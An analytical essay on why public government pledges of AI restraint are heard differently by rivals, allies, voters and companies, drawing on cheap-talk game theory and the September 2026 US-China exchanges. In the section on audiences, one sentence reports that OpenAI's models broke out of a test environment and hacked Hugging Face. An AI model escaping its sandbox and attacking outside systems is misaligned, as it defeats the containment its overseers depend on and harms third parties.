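# The multiple-audience problem in state declarations of restraint on military and frontier AI

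## What happens when several audiences hear the same declaration

A declaration of restraint is a government's public statement that it will limit or forgo something it could do with artificial intelligence (AI). For instance, it might promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, or to hold back the training of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. The government usually has one audience in mind, most often a rival state that it hopes to reassure. But allies, voters, legislators, armed forces and AI companies hear the same words, and each acts on what it then believes. The multiple-audience problem is that a statement that calms one audience can alarm or embolden another.

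For example, over five days in late September 2026, the American and Chinese governments made four public statements about AI, each with a somewhat different audience.

### One week in New York and Washington

On Sunday 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met the Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare a summit between their presidents. Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". The offer was for He and the officials behind him, who could infer that somebody senior in Washington was ready for a narrow arrangement. They could also see its limits, since the Americans had kept export controls on advanced chips out of the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026)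 reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The remark also reminded Americans who heard it that their country ranks first. According to ABC News, China's state news agency wrote only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

In 2026, President Donald Trump told several audiences at once, through a speech to the UN General Assembly, that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not "stifle growth", and *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) also reports his argument that whoever masters the technology first wins. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had just urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026), and they could infer that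 the United States would not sign up to any. American voters were six weeks from the midterm elections, which Trump mentioned while talking about Iran (The Straits Times, *Trump at UN*, 2026), and they could hear a president protecting an industry from foreign supervision. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who were due to ask the Security Council for nearly the opposite the next day, could conclude that the White House would not help them.

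Trump's speech was hardest for Chinese officials to interpret. Taken at face value, it meant that the United States was racing, but they had received Bessent's proposal two days earlier. Audiences also received different excerpts of the speech, and a speaker at the UN has little control over which parts are reported. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) puts the rejection in the headline but opens with Trump's assurance that America would lead "in a safe and responsible manner", and it includes his remark about watching AI closely through the Department of Justice.

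Early on Thursday 24 September, hours before the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) quotes the rest of the post: "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" His followers could conclude that the US gives nothing away by declining new rules, because China declines them too. AI executives had reason to read the post as a warning. Earlier that month, Trump had written about his administration's criminal and regulatory power over their companies and singled out Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Roytburg notes that the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

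Standing beside Trump at the White House a few hours later, Xi Jinping did not repeat the position Trump had ascribed to China. He said that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as some openness to setting boundaries. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, linked it to the Security Council debates the day before, where the scientist Yoshua Bengio and Pakistan's foreign minister had used almost the same words. Delegates from those debates could infer that China was on their side, as could the 29 countries in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July. American officials could observe that Xi's sentence names no system and no limit, and that he had come to Washington wanting looser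 chip controls.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that by Saturday the two governments had confirmed they would set up a channel for AI incidents. China's official summary of the leaders' meeting, published as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists the channel seventh of eight. The same item records an agreement to set up a China-US AI Dialogue, with the next exchange due in November.

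Anyone who had judged American policy by the General Assembly speech alone would have predicted the week's events badly. Trump's language had also changed since May, when he said that he and Xi "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article for a think tank friendly to the president, welcomed that remark as a major step. It is hard to tell from outside whether the policy changed between May and September or only the audience did, so foreign governments have to guess.

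### Who listens, and what they may do

None of the American statements that week was a declaration of restraint, and Xi's was a very loose one. A pledge with a real limit would have had at least six audiences that could make it succeed or make the government regret it.

| Audience | If it believes the pledge, it may help by | Or it may hurt by |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | holding back in turn | speeding up to overtake while the other side stands still |
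| Allies | making matching pledges | doubting their protection and building or buying their own |
| Legislature and voters | funding the pledge or writing it into law | punishing the government for giving an advantage away |
| Armed forces | changing doctrine, training and purchases | lobbying against the limit or working around it |
| AI companies | slowing down and opening up to testing | moving work abroad, or hurrying to finish before the limit bites |
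| Third states | copying the pledge and pressing others to | treating it as a way to keep them out of the technology |

Several of these reactions appeared in September. Pakistan's minister warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg read as a criticism of American chip controls. The companies also reacted as several audiences. Amodei had asked developers on 12 September to slow improvements to their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the idea, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the fears overblown. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts freely downloadable models, told the Council that the greater danger is a handful of companies and countries controlling the technology. He said that when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in the summer, safeguards on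 closed American models blocked his team from using them for defence, so the team turned to an open Chinese model. Delangue would therefore see an American pledge to restrict open models in the name of safety as a threat.

A government would ideally like its rival to see a pledge of restraint as firm and its own hawks to see it as a formality. This is difficult when the pledge is public, because the rival and the hawks can read each other's newspapers.

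### Why a rival discounts words alone

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing to make it, nobody can check it and it does not bind the speaker. Such a statement can still inform listeners if the speaker wants them to believe it only when it is true. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant, Sally, who alone knows her ability. The employer has a demanding job that suits a person of high ability and an undemanding one that suits a person of low ability. If Sally is happiest in the job that fits her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer believes what she says about her ability. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability even when hers is low, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

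A government that pledges restraint is in Sally's position. A restrained government is one that will hold back, and a racing government is one that will not. Both want the rival to hold back, the first because it wants the race to end and the second because it wants to win. A racing government would therefore make the same pledge as a restrained one, so the rival learns nothing from it. A statement is informative when only a government it truly describes would make it.

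Suppose the rival thinks there is a probability *p* that the speaker is restrained. Let *g* be what the rival gains by holding back alongside a restrained government, compared with racing on, and let *l* be what it loses by holding back against a racing one. It will hold back only if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, which means *p* must exceed *l*/(*g* + *l*). If the loss is three times the gain, the rival needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. Say it starts at 50 per cent. If both kinds of government would make the pledge, it stays at 50 per cent after hearing it and keeps racing. If a restrained government would always make the pledge but a racing one would do so only one time in five, hearing it raises *p* to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent, and the rival holds back. The increase depends on how likely a racing government would be to make the pledge, and the actual speaker's sincerity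 doesn't affect the calculation. These numbers are invented, and foreign ministries don't have real ones, but an analyst who can't explain why a racing government would have kept quiet has no reason to move from 50 per cent.

Cheap talk works when the speaker's and listener's interests align. A government that names the office that will answer an AI alert, for example, has no motive to give the wrong telephone number. Farrell and Rabin, drawing on a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, show that when a speaker wants to exaggerate only a little, vague claims can be believable where exact ones are not, because vague claims leave only exaggerations that are too large to be tempting. The more the two sides' interests diverge, the vaguer the talk has to be to stay believable, until it conveys nothing. In any of these cases, a listener can start from the plain meaning of the words and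 then ask why the speaker would want people to believe them.

### Making a pledge cost something

A costly signal is a statement or act that would be damaging for an insincere government to make or to go back on. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to send one in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government sinks costs when it spends money or gives up a capability that it cannot recover, as when it mobilises troops to show that it is serious about a threat. For AI restraint, the equivalent would be dismantling a working system or paying for foreign inspectors. A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example through a statute with penalties or a promise so public that breaking it would be humiliating.

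Sinking costs and tying hands work differently once a government is tempted to cheat. A government that has sunk costs has already spent the money and could still gain just as much by cheating. Its spending is persuasive only because a government that intended to race would have considered it a waste. A government that ties its hands spends nothing up front but makes cheating less attractive.

A public declaration ties a leader's hands only if some audience will punish the leader for breaking it. In a 1994 article on domestic audiences and international disputes, Fearon argued that leaders face audience costs, penalties usually imposed at home, for publicly committing to something and then backing out. Running that risk in a crisis shows an opponent that the commitment is serious and may also lock the leader into it. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) found hardly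 any evidence of this mechanism in crises since 1945, because leaders prefer to leave themselves a way out and publics care more about the policy than about consistency between words and deeds. They add that authoritarian governments do not perceive these domestic costs in the way the theory requires.

Both works are about threats of force, so applying them to promises of restraint is an extrapolation. In the few cases where Snyder and Borghard found audience costs, the public was hawkish before the leader made any threat. By the same reasoning, voters would punish a government for dropping an AI pledge only if they had wanted the restraint before the pledge. An American or Chinese government that says "our public would never forgive us" would then persuade a rival only about as far as the rival already believes that public wants restraint.

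Bessent's proposal of a joint channel with China conflicted somewhat with the president's campaign against AI rules and with investors' portrayal of China as the opponent in the AI race. The offer therefore had a small political downside at home, which the General Assembly speech did not. That alone gave Chinese officials some reason to give the offer more weight, but a government intent on racing might also have accepted such a small downside.

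### The question a drafter has to answer

A declaration of restraint must meet two conditions to work. The intended audience must believe it, which requires that a racing government would not make the same declaration. A restrained government must also still find the declaration worth making after considering how its allies, legislators, voters, generals, companies and third states will respond.

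These requirements conflict. Hostile reactions from the other audiences harm a government that makes a pledge, and that harm can make the pledge believable. But if the reactions would harm restrained and unrestrained governments equally, they add credibility only where the restrained government gains more from being believed. If the reactions are harsh enough, even the restrained government makes no pledge, and the rival learns nothing about which kind of government it faces.

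The difficulty long predates AI. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis studied how states project images of themselves that observers accept. He distinguished signals, whose meaning rests on convention and which a deceiver can send as easily as an honest state, from indices, which observers trust because they think the behaviour is tied to the state's true character. Thomas Schelling remarked in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that someone publicly invited to play chicken, the game in which two drivers steer at each other until one swerves, has just played if he says he would rather not. Similarly, a rival may see a state's public refusal to race as good sense while an ally sees it as lost nerve.

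Publicity can make a commitment more credible. Schelling's driver gains from throwing the steering wheel out of the window only if the other driver sees it go. A government can quietly drop a private promise, but legislators and allies can hold it to one they have heard. Publicity reduces credibility when the rival can see that a third party wanted the declaration, because the speaker then had a reason to make it that has nothing to do with restraint. It can also make governments vaguer. Snyder and Borghard cite Fearon's suggestions for why leaders blur their threats: a clear threat may upset a dovish public, or a hawkish ally may take it as a promise of support and provoke a fight. With a pledge of restraint, the drafter worries instead about a hawkish public and a nervous ally. In 1989 Joseph Farrell and the economist Robert Gibbons worked out, for one speaker and two listeners, when the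 second listener's presence makes the speaker more credible to the first and when it makes the speaker less so.

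## How to test whether a public pledge can be believed by two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who addresses two listeners through cheap talk. Only the speaker knows which of two possible states of the world is real. After hearing the speaker, each listener chooses between two actions. The outcome for everyone depends on the real state and the listeners' actions, so the speaker's words matter only if they change what a listener does.

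Farrell and Gibbons mostly had firms, bosses and politicians in mind. Their model can be applied to a declaration of restraint if state 1 means that the government is restrained and state 2 that it is racing. The listeners are a rival and an ally. If they believe that the government is restrained, the rival holds back and the ally hedges by building or buying its own protection. Otherwise, the rival races and the ally stays loyal. Both listeners want to know the truth, because each of their actions suits only one of the states. An ally that has already decided to hedge whatever it hears can be left out, because the speaker can't influence it.

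### Four numbers and two sums

Four numbers describe the speaker's interests. For a restrained government, *v*₁ is the gain from having the rival know the truth rather than think the government is racing. For a racing government, *v*₂ is the gain from having the rival know the truth rather than think the government is restrained. The government's corresponding gains from the ally's beliefs are *w*₁ and *w*₂. A negative number means the government would prefer that listener to be mistaken.

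Here is an illustration with invented numbers.

| | Restrained government (state 1) | Racing government (state 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival knows the truth | *v*₁ = 3 (rival holds back instead of racing) | *v*₂ = −2 (rival races instead of holding back) |
| Ally knows the truth | *w*₁ = −1 (ally hedges instead of staying loyal) | *w*₂ = 3 (ally stays loyal instead of hedging) |
| Both know the truth | 2 | 1 |

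Suppose the government speaks privately to the rival. A restrained government gains 3 by being honest, but a racing one would lose 2, so it also claims to be restrained and the rival learns nothing. If the government speaks privately to the ally instead, a racing government would gladly tell the truth, but a restrained one would pretend to be racing to avoid losing 1. The ally therefore learns nothing from a private assurance that the government isn't really slowing down. In general, the speaker can be honest with a single listener only if both numbers for that listener are zero or more.

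In public, the government can't deceive the rival without also deceiving the ally. Payoffs are measured relative to what a government gets when both listeners misjudge it, so lying yields zero. A restrained government that tells the truth gets 3 − 1 = 2, and a racing one gets −2 + 3 = 1. Both kinds of government do better by telling the truth, so both listeners can believe them. The general condition is that *v*₁ + *w*₁ and *v*₂ + *w*₂ are both zero or more.

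A government that publicly declares restraint gets its rival to hold back but loses its ally's loyalty. In the example, a restrained government values the rival's holding back at 3 and the ally's loyalty at 1, so it makes the declaration, while a racing government values them at 2 and 3 and does not. The rival can believe the declaration because only a restrained government would gain from making it.

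Changing one number is enough to undo this result. If *w*₁ is −4, perhaps because the ally would expel the government's forces from its territory, the first sum falls to −1 and a restrained government would lose by declaring its restraint. If *w*₂ is only 1, because a racing government would lose little without the ally, the second sum falls to −1. The racing government then makes the same pledge as the restrained one, so the pledge no longer distinguishes them.

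Suppose instead that hedging by the ally would hurt both kinds of government equally. With the numbers for the rival unchanged, a restrained government will still make the pledge if the loss is at most 3, and a racing one will keep quiet only if the loss is at least 2. The pledge is therefore believable if the loss is between 2 and 3. If a racing government valued the rival's holding back more than a restrained government did, no equal loss would work, because any loss large enough to deter the racing government would also deter the restrained one.

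For frontier AI this is a serious possibility. A government that expects the winner of the race to take everything may value having its rival stand still far more than anything an ally could offer. If *v*₂ were −6 in the example, the second sum would be −3. Chinese officials who took Trump's General Assembly speech at face value would put *v*₂ very low for the United States. They would then find it hard to believe an American pledge to stop training the most capable models, even if the allies' anger were real. Winning matters less for narrower pledges, so a second audience has a better chance of making them believable.

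### Discipline, subversion and the cases around them

Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases, according to whether the speaker can be honest in private with each listener and in public with both. They call it discipline when one listener's presence makes the speaker honest with the other, and subversion when it prevents honesty that would have been possible in private. The numbers in this table are again invented, with the rival's pair first.

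| Case | *v* | *w* | Sums | Honest with rival alone? | Honest with ally alone? | Honest in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3, 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1, 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | (3, −2) | (−1, 3) | 2, 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Subversion | (2, 1) | (−3, 1) | −1, 2 | Yes | No | No |
| No communication | (3, −2) | (−4, 3) | −1, 1 | No | No | No |

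The pledge in the first illustration is an example of mutual discipline. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not. Neither would believe the firm in private. A public statement may be believable because the firm's temptation to overstate its profits to the bond-raters is offset by its temptation to understate them to the union.

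Subversion requires a situation where even a racing government wants the rival to know the truth. Suppose the rival is unsure whether software may act on missile-warning data before a person has checked it. If the rival believes that a person always checks, it can relax its own alert. If it believes that the software acts alone, it will avoid tests and flights that the software could misread. Because a mistake could start a war, the government wants the rival to know the truth in either case, so *v* = (2, 1). But the ally takes a human check to mean a slower defence, and it hedges if it hears of one. If that lowers the government's payoff by 3, then *w* = (−3, 1), and a government that keeps the human check would rather let the world think that the software acts alone. It can still tell the rival the truth in private if the rival keeps it secret, but a rival who wanted to split the alliance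 might well pass it on.

If the loss from the ally's hedging were only 1, the government could tell the truth in public, and the ally would learn something it could not have learned from a private conversation. With these payoffs, there is full communication when *w*₁ is zero or more, one-sided discipline when it is between −2 and zero, and subversion when it is below −2.

In this model, subversion can't happen with both listeners at once. If the government would be honest with the rival alone and with the ally alone, all four numbers are zero or more, and so are the sums, so it would also be honest in public. Farrell and Gibbons still warn that if heads of state had to negotiate entirely in public, posturing for the audience might drive out all the real content.

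Listeners may ignore even a declaration that passes the test. If everyone assumes that declarations carry no information, no government has a reason to choose its words carefully, and the assumption becomes true. Farrell and Gibbons call this a pooling equilibrium, and it exists whatever the payoffs are. They argue that a speaker can sometimes escape it by explaining its own incentives. A restrained government in the mutual discipline case could say, "If we were racing, we wouldn't make this statement, because it would lose us an ally we need more than we need you to hold back." A rival that agrees about the payoffs can't dispute the logic. The argument works when, without a declaration, both listeners would act on the same guess about the government, for example that it is racing. It can fail when they would act on opposite guesses.

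### Why a government may prefer to stay vague

Listeners who hear nothing informative keep their earlier beliefs. The rival holds back only if it is confident enough that the government is restrained, and the ally hedges if its confidence in that restraint exceeds its own threshold.

Suppose the rival and the ally both put the chance of restraint at 50 per cent. If the rival holds back at 40 per cent or more and the ally hedges only at 75 per cent or more, silence leaves the rival holding back and the ally loyal. With the payoffs from the mutual discipline example, a restrained government then gets 3 from silence and 2 from telling the truth in public, while a racing government gets 3 from silence and 1 from the truth. Because both kinds of government prefer silence, it gives the listeners no new information, and they keep acting on their 50 per cent estimate.

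Now suppose that both listeners are nervous. The rival holds back only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the government is restrained, and the ally hedges once it is more than 25 per cent sure. If the government stays silent, the rival races and the ally hedges. A restrained government gets −1 from silence and 2 from speaking, and a racing government gets −2 from silence and 1 from speaking, so both types would now rather tell the truth in public.

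Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with a boss who will promote one of two employees but would like to keep both. Each will leave if she learns the other is getting the job. As long as each thinks her chances are decent, the boss says nothing, even if an honest announcement would be believable. They describe this as remaining inscrutable. They also mention a government that plans to put a highway through one of two neighbourhoods and hopes residents of both will keep investing in the meantime.

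When silence leaves the rival holding back and the ally loyal, a restrained government prefers silence exactly when *w*₁ is negative, and a racing government prefers it exactly when *v*₂ is negative. These are also the conditions that make private assurances uninformative and public ones informative. So if only a public pledge could inform a rival that is already holding back and an ally that is already loyal, neither kind of government will want to make one.

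One-sided discipline is different because the two kinds of government don't both gain from silence. In the missile-warning example with *w*₁ = −1, suppose silence leaves the rival relaxed and the ally loyal. A government with a human check gets 2 from silence and 1 from speaking, so it prefers to keep quiet. The payoffs are reversed for a government that has automated the check, so it speaks up. Listeners can then infer from silence that there is a human check.

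Governments often have to say something about AI, since reporters ask and summits need a statement. A government that would rather stay silent can make a vague declaration instead. Both a restrained and a racing government could promise responsible development or human control without naming a system or a limit, so such a promise should barely change an audience's beliefs about which kind of government is making it. Xi's sentence at the White House about keeping AI "always under human control" would fit this pattern, though another possible explanation is that Chinese officials hadn't agreed on anything more specific. Analysts shouldn't treat vagueness as a sign of racing, since a restrained government with relaxed audiences has the same motive to be vague.

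The choice of forum can serve the same purpose. In the mutual discipline case, Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker who wants to reveal nothing to refuse to speak in public, though it may be willing to make meaningless private statements. A government fits this pattern if it reassures its rival and its ally separately but avoids saying anything definite when both can hear.

### Reputation, proof and listeners who affect each other

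Farrell and Gibbons leave reputation out of the model. Governments talk to the same rivals and allies for decades, so a government that expects to be punished later for a lie may be honest even when lying would benefit it in the model. Where *w*₂ = 1 and a racing government gains 1 by falsely declaring restraint, a penalty of more than 1 would deter a lie that was certain to be exposed. If the rival had only a one in ten chance of catching the lie, the penalty would have to be more than 10. Reputation will therefore help most with pledges whose breach would be obvious, and less with pledges about training runs or military software that outsiders rarely see.

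The model also assumes that the ally's action does not affect the rival, and vice versa. This is doubtful for AI. If a declaration persuades the rival to stop building autonomous weapons but frightens the ally into building its own, the rival has less to gain from holding back and may start again.

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, Li and Peeters (2016) ran an experiment with 216 students in which the listeners affected each other. One player was an established firm that knew whether its market was small, medium or large, and the other two decided whether to enter. A medium market had room for only one of them. The established firm always wanted to keep both out, so in theory its messages should have been uninformative. In practice they were partly informative, and the listeners noticed. Yet the efficient number of firms entered in only 34 per cent of cases,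 against 32 per cent when the established firm couldn't send messages and 80 per cent when everyone knew the size of the market. Li and Peeters suspect that the listeners were too cautious. The result gives some reason to doubt that a rival and an ally who are watching each other will make good use of a partly informative pledge, but it doesn't show whether discipline survives when listeners interact, because the speaker always wanted to deter entry.

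The analysis changes when a government can prove its claims. *Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler, 2008) compares public and private communication when the speaker can certify a statement. Mutual discipline then disappears. A restrained government with evidence can convince the rival in private, because a racing government has no such evidence to show, so it no longer needs the ally to be present. But Koessler finds that certification also makes a new failure possible, in which the government would reveal everything in private and nothing in public. Suppose *v* = (3, −4) and *w* = (−4, 3). A restrained government would prove its restraint to the rival alone, and a racing government would prove to the ally alone that it is racing. Each would lose 1 by proving what it is in public, so both would rather withhold the evidence. A drafter who can offer inspectors or technical monitoring therefore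 needs to decide who will see the results, and can't reuse the calculations for cheap talk.

### When there are more than two kinds of government

A real government may intend something between restraint and racing. Farrell and Gibbons point out that with three possible states of the world, a speaker may reveal one honestly and blur the other two together. McLean's (2008) master's thesis at Central European University, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, shows that a speaker who can be completely honest with each listener in private can still be completely honest with both in public. But a speaker who can be only partly honest with each in private may be unable to tell them anything in public. McLean calls this mutual subversion and illustrates it with an organiser who seeks money from two sponsors with opposed political views.

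In an AI version, a government might plan to stop training frontier models, to cap their size, or to race. In that order, the rival's payoffs are (2, 1, −4) and the ally's are (−4, 1, 2). In private, the government can tell the rival "we are stopping" when this is true, and otherwise say something noncommittal, which the rival takes to mean a cap. It can likewise tell the ally "we are racing" when this is true, and otherwise be noncommittal. In public, a government that announces a stop gets 2 − 4 = −2, and one that announces a race gets −4 + 2 = −2, so neither will make the announcement.

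The government that plans a cap would gain 2 by announcing it. But if only such governments announced caps, silence would show that a government planned one of the extremes, and a cautious rival would prepare for a race. A racing government wants to avoid this, so it would announce a cap too. Every government would then promise moderation, and nobody would learn anything from the promises.

McLean's setup makes partial honesty in private somewhat too easy for this purpose. The speaker gets zero for any wrong guess by a listener, so a racing government gains nothing from claiming to stop that it couldn't get from vague words. A real racing government would surely prefer a rival that stopped to one that only imposed a cap, so it would be tempted to claim that it was stopping. The private channel is therefore less reliable than the example suggests, though the reason the public channel fails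 still stands.

McLean also considers three audiences. In a case she calls two-sided discipline, neither of two audiences alone makes the speaker honest with the third, but the two together do. Suppose the rival contributes (3, −5) to the government's payoffs, and an ally and a legislature that funds racing each contribute (0, 3). If only the rival and the ally are listening, a racing government gets −5 + 3 = −2 from telling the truth, so it lies. If the legislature is listening too, the government gets 1 and tells the truth. The test for more audiences is the same as for two, with more terms in each sum.

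### What happened when people played the game

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, ran the first laboratory test of the Farrell and Gibbons model. Earlier work on multiple audiences was purely theoretical, including Maria Goltsman and Gregory Pavlov's generalisation to a continuum of states and actions.

Battaglini and Makarov recruited 48 Princeton students for four sessions of twelve and paid them between about $25 and $33 each. In each round the computer tossed a fair coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then told the receivers "Heads" or "Tails", truthfully or not. The receivers chose between two actions. Each session began with 18 rounds of one sender and one receiver, followed by 20 rounds with two receivers who saw the same message. The computer reassigned partners and roles every round. The five games with two receivers corresponded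 to the five cases in the model, and each combined a pair of the one-receiver games so that Battaglini and Makarov could measure the effect of adding a receiver.

The table gives the percentage of rounds in which senders told the truth in public and the percentage in which each receiver acted on the message. The theory predicts 100 per cent in the first three rows and 50 per cent in the others, because a message unrelated to the coin is right half the time. In the rows for one-sided discipline and subversion, receiver 1 is the one who shares the sender's interests.

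| Case | Senders telling the truth | Receiver 1 acting on the message | Receiver 2 acting on the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| One-sided discipline | 92 | 97 | 17 |
| Mutual discipline | 94 | 95 | 92 |
| Subversion | 80 | 22 | 69 |
| No communication | 56 | 55 | 70 |

Senders responded to the second listener much as Farrell and Gibbons would expect. In the mutual discipline case, they told the truth 43 and 63 per cent of the time in the two private games and 94 per cent of the time in public. In the subversion case, honesty fell from 97 per cent in private with the friendly receiver to 80 per cent in public, a smaller drop than the theory predicts. In all ten of Battaglini and Makarov's comparisons between private and public play, the senders' behaviour changed, or stayed the same, as predicted.

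Receivers did so in eight out of ten, and the most striking failure matters for a government drafting a pledge. Under one-sided discipline, the receiver whose interests clashed with the sender's acted on the message in only 17 per cent of rounds, although it was true in 92 per cent. The same receiver had acted on private messages in 56 per cent of rounds, even though senders were less honest in private. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these players focused on their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other receiver, whose presence kept the sender honest. In the subversion game, the friendly receiver overreacted to the other receiver's presence, acting on the message in only 22 per cent of rounds although it was true in 80 per cent.

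Players made fewer of these mistakes as the rounds went on, and they improved fastest in the games they had found hardest. *Cheap talk with multiple audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2014), the journal version, also reports that some people were systematically truthful as senders and trusting as receivers.

In a second experiment, reported in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013) also found that public communication disciplines senders, but the effect was "much weaker than predicted by the theory". They attribute part of the shortfall to the difficulty of reasoning about a second listener.

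These experiments support the direction of the theory more than its exact predictions. The Princeton students could see the payoffs, whereas a foreign ministry has to guess what another government wants. The students also had 20 rounds to learn, while a government may get only one chance to interpret a particular pledge. Both differences suggest that real audiences will be worse at spotting discipline than the students were. But ministries employ full-time specialists, who have months to think rather than seconds.

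### The test as a procedure

A drafter can run the test on a planned declaration, and an analyst can run it on one that another government has made.

1. Write down the exact claim and the two kinds of government that might make it: one that will keep to it and one that won't. If there is a plausible middle plan, treat it as a third kind.
2. List the audiences whose behaviour depends on which kind they think they are facing. Cross out any that would do the same regardless.
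3. For each kind of government and each audience, decide whether the government would want that audience to know the truth. If both kinds would want the rival to know, a private message may be enough.
4. Add up the audiences for the racing government. Would it give up what it gets from its allies, legislators and companies in exchange for a rival that holds back? If it would, the rival has no reason to believe the declaration.
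5. Do the same for the restrained government. If it would refuse the exchange, it won't make the declaration, and the drafter should look for a narrower pledge or a private channel.
6. Work out what each audience will do if the government says nothing definite. If silence already suits both kinds of government, expect vague language, and don't read much into it.
7. Change the guesses one at a time, starting with how much a racing government would gain if the rival stood still, since this is usually the hardest to estimate. If a small change reverses the answer, the declaration needs a costly act behind it.
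8. If the declaration still passes, have officials explain to the rival what a racing government would lose by making it. The Princeton students who most needed to notice the other listener were the ones who overlooked it.

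## Working out how allies will react to a pledge made to a rival

The test in the previous section requires a number for how much harm an ally's reaction would do, and a drafter usually has only a guess. American officials have had to make that guess at least twice, in 2016 and in 2021 and 2022, when they considered promising restraint in the use of nuclear weapons. Allies objected both times, and neither president made the promise. These two episodes are the closest precedent for an AI pledge, and alliance theory helps explain them.

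### Two fears that pull in opposite directions

An ally may fear abandonment, meaning that its partner won't defend it, or entrapment, meaning that its partner will drag it into a conflict it doesn't want. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) argued that a state can rarely ease one of these fears without increasing the other. The state has to decide how firmly to support its ally and how firmly to treat its adversary, and each decision affects the other. If it conciliates the adversary, the ally wonders whether the next concession will come at its expense. If it stands firm, the ally worries about being pulled into a fight.

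A declaration of AI restraint is a form of conciliation, so Snyder's theory predicts that it will make allies more afraid of abandonment and less afraid of entrapment. An ally's overall reaction depends on which fear was stronger beforehand, so one that already thinks its partner reckless might welcome the pledge.

Snyder's main historical example is the decade before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, understood that Germany felt encircled as Britain drew closer to France and Russia. He could do little to calm the Germans because he feared France and Russia would desert Britain if he tried.

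Snyder thought the problem was milder when two superpowers dominated, as they did when he was writing. The United States and the Soviet Union could conciliate each other fairly freely because their allies couldn't change sides. If the competition between the United States and China resembles that period, Washington's limits on its own use of AI won't drive Japan to change sides. But an ally in that position can still arm itself, which American officials worried about when they debated nuclear policy.

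A government may try to escape the dilemma by sounding firm to its ally and conciliatory to its rival. It wants to restrain the ally without alienating it and deter the rival without provoking it, which Snyder calls the straddle problem. Messages that serve all these aims have to be ambiguous, so somebody is likely to misread them, and diplomatic channels also leak. Consistent messages are easier to understand, but a government that consistently conciliates its rival risks alienating its ally.

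### Why allies need more convincing than adversaries

The United States promises to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, to deter attacks on them. Strategists call this extended deterrence. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, remarked that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviets, but that "it takes a 95 percent credibility to reassure the allies" (as quoted in Santoro and Glosserman 2016, *Healey is Wrong*).

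Healey's figures were rough, but a simple calculation shows how they could both be right. An attacker holds back if the chance of retaliation, multiplied by the damage retaliation would do, exceeds the gain it hopes for. If the damage would be 20 times the gain, any chance above 5 per cent is enough. An ally arms itself if the chance of being let down, multiplied by what it would then lose, exceeds the cost of its own weapons. If the loss would be 20 times that cost, the ally will rely on its partner only when the chance of being let down is below 5 per cent.

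Suppose a pledge of restraint lowers everyone's estimate of the chance of an American response from 95 per cent to 80. The adversary is still easily deterred, but the ally's chance of being let down has risen from 5 per cent to 20, and weapons of its own start to seem worth the cost. A general who tells the drafter that the pledge leaves deterrence intact and an ambassador who reports that the ally is alarmed may both be right.

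Santoro and Glosserman, who ran discussions between American and Asian strategists, argued that Healey's rule no longer held. By 2016, they wrote, allies believed that Washington would defend them but doubted that North Korea, China and Russia believed it. One Japanese participant was confident that the United States would retaliate after a North Korean attack and added, "The problem is I won't care. I'll be dead." Such an ally wants to know whether the pledge will make an attack more likely, so a statement that its partner remains committed isn't enough.

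### The American nuclear reviews

In 2016 President Barack Obama considered declaring that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first, a policy known as no first use. According to a newspaper column by Josh Rogin, reprinted by Jewish World Review, the governments of Japan, South Korea, France and Britain all privately expressed concern. Japan in particular thought that deterrence would suffer.

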